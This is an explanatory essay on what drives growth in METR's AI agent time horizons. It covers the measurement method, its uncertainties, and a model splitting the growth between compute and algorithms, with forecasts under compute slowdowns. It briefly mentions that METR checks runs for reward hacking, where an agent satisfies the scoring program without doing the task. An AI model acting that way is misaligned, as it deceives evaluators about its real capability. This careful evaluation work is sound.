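# What drives longer AI task horizons: memory and GPU clusters, or algorithms and training

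## What a time horizon measures, and the explanations for its growth

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, edit files and react to the results over many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit, developed the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, including a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By early 2026, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

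While horizons grew, AI companies trained models on larger clusters of chips, let them handle more text at once and compute for longer on each task, improved their methods and data, and added a great deal of training by trial and error. Any of these changes could explain the growth, and forecasts depend on which ones did. If the growth came mostly from more chips, the trend depends on companies buying many more of them each year, whereas growth from better methods might continue even if spending slowed.

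### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The original set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, and it takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the solver works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a script to do it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

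Skilled professionals attempt the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than the ordinary mean would. Where METR had no reliable human times, it used estimates.

The agent then attempts the same tasks. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its action loop. It attempted each task about eight times in the original study, and attempts each six times in the current procedure, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Staff also look for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

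The last step is to fit a curve. If *t* is the human time of a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the method assumes that the agent succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, so the step from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as the step from 5 to 10 hours. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half whatever *β* is. A standard regression finds the *h* and *β* that best match the agent's results.

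Suppose an agent tries four tasks nine times each. It succeeds eight times on a 4-minute task, six times on a 16-minute task, three times on a 64-minute task and once on a 256-minute task. With *β* = 1 and *h* = 32 minutes, the formula becomes 32/(32 + *t*), which gives the observed success rates of 8/9, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/9. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore 32 minutes, even though no task in the set takes 32 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 8 minutes, since 32/(32 + 8) = 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

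A 32-minute horizon refers to tasks that take people 32 minutes, not to how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

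The horizon also doesn't directly depend on how much text a model can hold. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, or a search for scattered facts in ten million words as a long one. Many workers could split such jobs among themselves. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Letting a model hold a hundred times more text would lengthen its horizon only if that helped it finish tasks of this kind.

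### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). At that rate, the horizon slightly more than triples each year. OpenAI's o3, the newest model in the study, was above this trend, and they suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The older suite had given 165 and 109 days for those periods. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for part of the apparent acceleration, since two early versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new suite and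 GPT-5 scored higher. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both suites, so the two are far from independent.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | METR |
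| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to this series in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran the model's successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what it could do. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", relying mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic.

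On 20 November 2026, METR published a revised measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The revision adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

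### How far to trust the numbers

The intervals in the table are wide because the suite has too few long tasks. When an agent solves nearly everything in the suite, there are few failures from which to locate the 50% point, so a handful of results can move the estimate by hours. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a later note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors relayed a colleague's warning that if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates the length of long tasks, it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

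*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which gives some reassurance about the trend's slope. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in human task times as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

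Another problem is that doublings do not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models and let task difficulty for AI rise unevenly with the time humans take. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, but it can hardly account for growth in 2025, when the best models already had horizons of about an hour or more. According to the METR note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, a doubling every three and a half months.

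*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, argues that the exponential trend emerges "almost tautologically" from the logistic fit. The worked example illustrates the argument. If the agent's horizon doubles from 32 to 64 minutes with *β* unchanged, its average success on the four tasks rises from 50% to 61%, and another doubling takes it to 71%. Because the tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, steady gains in average success produce exponential growth in the horizon. But nothing in the method makes scores rise steadily. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit doesn't use release dates, and they treat the exponential growth over time as an empirical finding.

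The critique does affect how much we can infer from the size of an increase in time horizon. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmarks may show which of two models is better without showing by how much. METR uses human time to address this problem, but it works badly in the flat stretch below 30 minutes. This matters when looking for causes, because a study that relates percentage changes in horizon to percentage changes in computing power assumes that equal percentages mean the same thing all along the scale.

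Horizons also vary by type of work, and the same METR note reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The gap may also be large for ordinary office and research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 and 41 times longer than horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model, so the exact ratios are shaky, though the direction is easier to believe. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

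It is less clear whether real-world horizons also grow more slowly. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. An explanation of METR's trend mainly explains progress on well-specified software tasks.

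### The candidate causes

Kwa and colleagues compared a sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and the newer o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and its failures were on harder tasks. They attribute the longer horizons to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger reasoning and more skilful use of tools, but this does not explain what improved those abilities.

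**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More of it allows a larger model, more training data, or both. A **cluster** connects thousands of chips so that training takes months instead of decades. Companies also use clusters for research runs other than the final training run (experiment compute) and for serving finished models to customers. A company can therefore double its chips without doubling the training compute of its next model.

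"Memory" can refer here to GPU memory, the context window or agent memory. GPU memory is the fast memory attached to AI chips. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its working data. That data includes the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text the model is processing, and grows as the text gets longer. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Agent memory is the notes, files and summaries an agent uses to store information outside that window.

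Longer tasks might need more of all three, since a day of debugging produces a lot of text. The failed runs are only weak evidence for this. None of the named failure categories was running out of context, although an agent that repeats a failed action may have lost track of its earlier attempt.

**Inference compute** is the computation a trained model uses while it works, which researchers often count in tokens. An agent with a larger allowance can reason for longer, test its work and try another approach. METR sets token and time limits on each run, so part of the growth in time horizons could reflect more computation per task.

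**Algorithmic progress** is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better methods or better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from this progress, so if a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, each operation counts as two of the old ones.

**Post-training** is all the training that follows pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score for the result. The timing of the faster trend fits this explanation. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the January 2026 release, ties the fast pace to the scaling up of reinforcement learning and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once such training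 takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Reinforcement learning might also raise METR's measure more than everyday usefulness, because it works best where a program can check the answer, and METR built its original suite from tasks of that kind.

### What it means to explain the growth

A success curve that fits the data well reveals little about why models fail on harder problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compares it with a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two formulas rank the models in nearly the same order and give horizons of similar size. One popular explanation is that agents run a small risk of a fatal mistake at every step, which would make long tasks fail more often. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cautions that applying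 this explanation to horizon data requires a link between steps and human time, and that long tasks may not begin the way short ones do.

Here, a factor explains part of the growth if changing it alone would change the horizon. METR has run one comparison that nearly isolates a factor. When it moved to new evaluation software in January 2026, it tested the same models on the same tasks under both systems, which used somewhat different scaffolds. On the enlarged task suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes under the old system and 119 under the new one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. This change explains almost none of the trend, though a very different scaffold might have a larger effect. Outsiders have no such test for most other factors, because a company's new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data, methods and post-training at once.

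Even perfect experiments would not always give a single correct percentage for each cause. Suppose more compute doubles a 10-minute horizon and better algorithms triple it, so together they raise it to 60 minutes. If compute comes first, it adds 10 of the 50 extra minutes, or 20%. If it comes second, it raises the horizon from 30 to 60 minutes and adds 30 of the 50, or 60%. Measuring growth on a logarithmic scale removes the ambiguity in this case, because compute then accounts for 39% of the growth in either order.

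Shares calculated on a logarithmic scale are independent of the order in which the factors are counted only if each factor multiplies the horizon by the same amount whatever the level of the other. Many methods help more in larger models. Suppose more compute alone doubles a 10-minute horizon, while better algorithms triple the horizon at the old level of compute but multiply it by six at the new one. The final horizon is 120 minutes, and compute's share of the growth is 28% if compute is counted first or 56% if algorithms are.

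The factors also contribute to one another. A larger cluster lets researchers run more experiments, some of which lead to better algorithms. A company would still have those algorithms if it had fewer chips only for the final training run, but it might not have discovered them with fewer chips overall. Compute therefore accounts for more of the growth in time horizons when it includes the chips used for experiments.

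## A model that splits horizon growth between compute and algorithms

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence of algorithms on chips mathematically. It forecasts what would happen to time horizons if companies could no longer expand their computing power as fast as they had up to 2025. The forecast requires an estimate of how far a horizon grows when training compute rises and algorithms stay the same, and that estimate can also be used to divide past growth between compute and algorithms. At the original seven-month doubling time, each accounts for about half. The faster growth since 2024 is much harder to divide.

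### The equation for horizon growth

The model starts from

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

where *Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so that *AC* is effective compute. *F* is whatever smooth function connects effective compute to the horizon.

Using *A* and *C* only as a product relies on the strong assumption that a better method helps small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some methods help more at larger scales, so growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

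Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth of effective compute is the growth of *C* plus the growth of *A*. The compute elasticity, *γ*, is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute with algorithms held fixed. A 1% rise in *A* has the same effect, which gives

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

With an elasticity of 0.5, quadrupling either compute or efficiency would double the horizon, and quadrupling both would quadruple it. "Growth" in these equations means the change in a quantity's natural logarithm over a year, so a quantity that doubles in a year grows by 0.69 log units.

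### How compute pays for better algorithms

The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *φ*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is experiment compute, and the exponent *λ* sets how much progress speeds up when a company runs more experiments. A positive *φ* means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The equation does not include researchers or AI agents that do research.

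Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*φ*. Suppose experiment compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve very quickly, the bottom of this fraction grows faster than the top, and progress slows down. If they improve slowly, the top grows faster and progress speeds up. The rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*φ*) × growth of *E*

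Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any gap from this steady rate closes within months, because experiment compute is growing so quickly.

Their last step assumes that training compute and experiment compute each stay a fixed share of a company's total compute for research and development (R&D). Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the two equations combine into one:

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*φ*) × growth of R&D compute

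If *γ* is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. Algorithms still contribute to the horizon, but compute growth determines how fast they improve.

Whitfill and colleagues base their argument that *γ* is constant on two trends. METR's horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's R&D compute, which the researchers reconstructed from tax filings and estimates by Epoch AI, grew at an approximately constant rate over the same period. The two rates were nearly equal. If both were constant, the factor connecting them must have been constant too, and *F* must be a power law, with the horizon proportional to (*AC*)^*γ*.

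The assumption of fixed shares is hard to check because outsiders barely know what the shares are. One of the paper's robustness checks takes training to be a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, citing an Epoch AI analysis of spending in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) takes research compute to be a third of training compute, based on a press report about the same company and year. The first figure implies nine units of experiments for every unit of training, and the second implies one unit of experiments for every three of training. The fixed-share equation would hold at either ratio as long as training and experiments grew at the same rate, but when the ratio is this uncertain for a single year, there is little hope of checking whether it has stayed the same.

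### Estimating the elasticity from two model families

The two trends cannot prove that compute caused horizons to grow. OpenAI's staff also grew fairly steadily, by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and anything that grows exponentially will look proportional to the time horizon on a logarithmic chart.

The trends also cannot determine the elasticity. Suppose training compute grows 3.9-fold a year while the horizon doubles every seven months. These figures fit an elasticity of 0.88 if algorithms have not improved, or 0.45 if algorithms have become 3.5 times as efficient each year. To tell these cases apart, researchers need models that differ in compute but use the same algorithms.

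Whitfill and colleagues chose two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because training methods and data quality changed little within each family, while training compute varied by a factor of about 10,000. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and Qwen 2.5 comes in sizes starting at half a billion.

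They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, although less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then fitted parallel lines relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of the horizon, with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Across 30 data points, the shared slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for the different starting levels (a "shared slope *R*²" of 0.906).

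The largest models did somewhat worse than the slope predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text. A larger model needs more text to make the best use of its compute, so the 405-billion-parameter version may have gained less than its training compute would suggest. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published formula that predicts a model's training error from its size and the amount of data. They replaced the actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same error. This raised the shared-slope *R*² to 0.949.

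The elasticity was about 0.454. Doubling training compute with the same algorithms would therefore lengthen the horizon by 37%, and a tenfold increase would make it 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon through compute alone would take about 4.6 times as much compute.

The fit is good, but the 30 points come from fewer than 30 models, since one Qwen model supplies a point for each benchmark. A high *R*² is also unsurprising when larger models nearly always do better than smaller ones from the same family. A stricter test is whether the relationship is a straight line, and the results there are less clear. A curve that allowed the elasticity to fall as compute grows raised the *R*² to 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, and they point out that it would fit any other theory with a constant elasticity equally well.

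The elasticity of 0.454 also may not apply to current models. Both model families date from 2024, before companies had scaled up reinforcement learning. METR puts the horizon of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the same year, at about 5 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little with task length in that range, so a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. The estimate could therefore be too high for models with horizons of several hours.

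### Dividing the growth

Once the elasticity is known, the first equation can be used to calculate the rate of algorithmic progress. Dividing horizon growth by the elasticity gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the growth of *A*. Whitfill and colleagues did this for all the non-Chinese models in METR's data whose training compute is known or estimated. They found that *A* grew by 1.27 log units a year, which means algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. The 95% interval is 0.67 to 3.61 log units, or about 2 to 37 times a year.

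The same numbers can be used to split the horizon growth itself, although the paper does not do this and the result is only an illustration. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 0.693 × 12/7, or 1.19 log units a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62 log units of annual growth in effective compute. Algorithms account for 1.27 of these, which leaves 1.35 for training compute. This is 3.9-fold growth a year, slightly less than the four- to fivefold growth Epoch AI had estimated for the leading models. Training compute therefore accounts for 52% of the horizon growth and algorithms for 48%.

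The even split is much less certain than these percentages suggest. If compute growth stays at 1.35, the share from algorithms ranges from 33% to 73% across the 95% interval. The split depends almost entirely on the elasticity. If the elasticity is lower, the known growth in compute explains less of the growth in horizons, so algorithms must explain more.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a similar split for a different outcome, the time people saved when they used language models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. In that experiment, 56% of the gain from newer models came from compute and 44% from algorithms. But the estimated effect of compute was statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.31), so the result adds little support for the split.

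The illustration gives very different results for the period since 2024. The table repeats the calculation with the doubling times from METR's original suite (109 days, or 3.6 months) and its enlarged suite (89 days), keeping the elasticity at 0.454 and the growth of training compute at 1.35.

| Horizon doubles every | Horizon growth | Growth in effective compute needed | From training compute | Left over | Compute's share |
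|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 52% |
| 3.6 months | 2.31 | 5.09 | 1.35 | 3.74 | 27% |
| 89 days | 2.84 | 6.26 | 1.35 | 4.91 | 22% |

*Growth figures are in log units a year.*

All the acceleration ends up in the "left over" column because the calculation holds everything else fixed. Taken literally, the 3.6-month row would mean that algorithms became 42 times as efficient each year. More likely, much of the remainder is something other than algorithms. Economists face the same problem when they divide a country's growth among labour, machinery and a remainder they label technology, which also includes everything they failed to measure.

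Reinforcement learning is one candidate. It adds to *C* if the estimates of training compute include it, but a company may also get much more from each operation spent on reinforcement learning than from one spent on pretraining, and that difference would count as better algorithms in the model. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post that predates most of the recent growth, treats the boost from reinforcement learning as a one-time gain that moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The gain has since exceeded that, because two years of 3.6-month doublings put horizons about 23 months ahead of the seven-month trend.

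The model also has no term for inference compute, so any longer horizon that results from it counts as algorithmic progress. Kwa and colleagues noted that o1 and o3 had begun to use more computation while working on a task. The elasticity may have changed too. If it had roughly doubled, training compute and algorithms could have kept growing at their old rates and horizons would still have doubled every 3.6 months.

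The acceleration is also a problem for the theory behind the forecast. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to the growth of R&D compute, a 3.6-month doubling would have required compute to grow about 14-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold. Whitfill and colleagues' series for OpenAI stays close to a straight line through 2025. Either horizon growth can speed up without a matching increase in compute, or the 2024–2025 growth was a temporary departure from the relationship.

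### Algorithms' share when compute pays for them

The 48% is the share of horizon growth that came directly from using each operation more efficiently, whatever made that efficiency possible. Without the growth in compute, horizons would have grown about half as fast only if algorithms had still improved at the same rate. But in Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which need chips. If compute stopped growing, progress in algorithms would eventually slow towards zero, and horizon growth would slow with it. In that case, compute is responsible for the whole trend, half directly and half through algorithms.

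The two readings lead to different predictions if compute growth falls by half. Horizon growth would fall by 26% if algorithms kept improving as before, but by 50% if their improvement depended entirely on experiment compute.

Better algorithms also depend on researchers' labour, so in an appendix Whitfill and colleagues replace experiment compute in the second equation with a combination of compute and labour, *E*^(1 − *α*) × *L*^*α*. They take *α* to be 0.67, from an earlier estimate for OpenAI, so labour has twice the weight of compute. Halving compute growth still lowers horizon growth by about 45%. Adding labour makes little difference because staff numbers grew only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than compute.

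| If compute growth halves and algorithms depend on | Horizon growth falls by | A 7-month doubling becomes |
|---|---|---|
| neither compute nor labour | 26% | 9.4 months |
| compute and labour | about 45% | about 13 months |
| compute alone | 50% | 14 months |

The middle row assumes human labour. If AI agents can do research, effective labour might grow much faster than a company can hire. If it grew tenfold a year, with compute growing at 1.35 log units before the slowdown, the appendix formula would give a fall of about 27%, close to the case in which algorithms do not depend on compute. A compute slowdown would eventually limit this labour too, because AI agents run on chips, though better algorithms would let the same chips run more agents.

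The formula in the appendix also assumes a fixed value for how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, progress stalls when compute runs short.

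Two versions of the model give opposite answers. The first uses research compute itself as the input. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more researchers would produce no extra progress without more large experiments.

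The second result would support Whitfill and colleagues' choice to leave labour out, but its data are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) covers a wider set of limits. In its model, a shortage of human labour, experiment compute or inference compute can slow the improvement of algorithms, and a shortage of training compute or data can hold back capabilities even when algorithms are improving. Whitfill and colleagues' main model includes only experiment compute and training compute, so it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI at an increasing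 pace without more chips. They acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such process begins.

That period may already be ending. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI research labour probably caused most of the acceleration.

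### The forecast under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 OpenAI's compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

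Such a slowdown is likely at some point, because larger investments take longer to carry out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent chips almost immediately, while a data centre costing about $3 billion takes one to two years to build. An investment of around $300 billion would require a new cutting-edge chip factory, which takes four to five years.

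If compute followed its old trend, the model would predict a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029. With the slowdown, it predicts 2033. At 80% success, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows. Milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown are hardly affected.

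The delays get longer still if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity fall as compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Kwa and colleagues had expected compute limits to slow horizon growth only "somewhat", with companies partly making up for it by investing more in algorithms. Companies can't do that in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, because the only way to invest in algorithms is to run more experiments, which also need compute.

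The forecast dates already look too late. Kwa and colleagues treat a one-month task as roughly 166 hours of work, about eight doublings from o1's 39-minute horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, which is a little under four doublings short. A model would reach one month in the first half of 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in the first half of 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling. These dates are rough because the starting estimate is imprecise and METR cannot yet reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But if either is close, AI will reach a one-month horizon before OpenAI's compute growth slows much, and the slowdown will mainly delay longer horizons.

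## Comparing released models by training compute and time horizon

The even split between compute and algorithms was based on training compute growing about fourfold a year. The largest training runs have grown at roughly that rate, but the models with the longest time horizons have often come from smaller runs. Compute therefore explains less of the growth in time horizons up to 2025 than the even split suggests. Training runs appear to have grown again in 2026, and a larger model may account for part of at least one recent jump in time horizon.

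### A regression across released models

The simplest comparison is *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. It takes 50% horizons from METR's interactive chart and training compute from Epoch AI's database, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of both. The slope is 0.694, so ten times the compute goes with a horizon about five times as long. The fit is loose, with an *R*² of 0.73. A second line, fitted to only four GPT models, has a slope of 0.509, or 3.2 times the horizon for ten times the compute. This line fits much better, but four points are a weak test.

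Both slopes are steeper than the compute elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues found within the Llama and Qwen families. Newer models usually have both more training compute and better algorithms than older ones, so a regression on compute alone includes the effect of better algorithms in the compute slope. The post's author acknowledges this, giving the example of Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, which used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

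How much this inflates the slope depends on how closely compute and algorithmic progress rise together. If every model exactly followed the average trends behind the even split, the regression slope would be 0.88, the elasticity that fits those trends when none of the gain is attributed to algorithms. Models like Qwen2 72B, which came late but used little compute, bring the slope closer to 0.454. Errors in the compute estimates also lower it. A slope of 0.694 is therefore compatible with an elasticity of 0.454.

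Release date predicted the horizon better than compute did, which surprised the author. Compute could still be important, because later models benefit from all earlier improvements, including more compute, and release date reflects their combined effect. Dates are also exact, while many compute figures are estimates. Another reason, suggested by one commenter, is that the sample consists mostly of frontier models. If it included models of all sizes, compute would vary much more and its effect would probably be easier to see.

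Missing data now make an update difficult. In 2025, Epoch AI's database already lacked compute figures for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4 models. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of the database's 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. As of May 2026, METR also had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

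A regression on the remaining models would mostly describe how companies trained models before they scaled up reinforcement learning. Another commenter on the post notes that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with scaled-up reinforcement learning, lie above a line drawn through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model's total training compute also doesn't show how the company divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the best division is unknown.

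### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

Ordinary benchmarks cover far more models than METR's tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use these benchmarks to study how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can do after good post-training, and whether that limit changes over time. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. The six benchmarks cover instruction following (IFEval), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and two kinds of reasoning problem (BBH and MuSR).

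For each benchmark, they estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. A percentile is safer than the single best score, which may be a fluke. The curve has the form

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bz*))

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, *y*₀ is the lowest level of the curve and *L* is its total rise. The other two parameters set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above. At 10^24 FLOP, the attainable scores are 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

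Zhang and colleagues tested whether the limit moves by fitting the curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next, using four periods, the last ending in March 2025. If nothing had changed, about 2% of the newer models would beat the old curve. The actual share stayed within two percentage points of that on GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR. In mathematics, and to a lesser extent in instruction following, more of the newer models beat the curve fitted to the earliest period than would be expected if nothing had changed.

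A two-point margin is less impressive than it sounds, because the share of models above the curve can't fall below zero, so even a curve that was far too high would miss by only two points. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. The later periods also lasted only three months each, so slow progress had little time to show.

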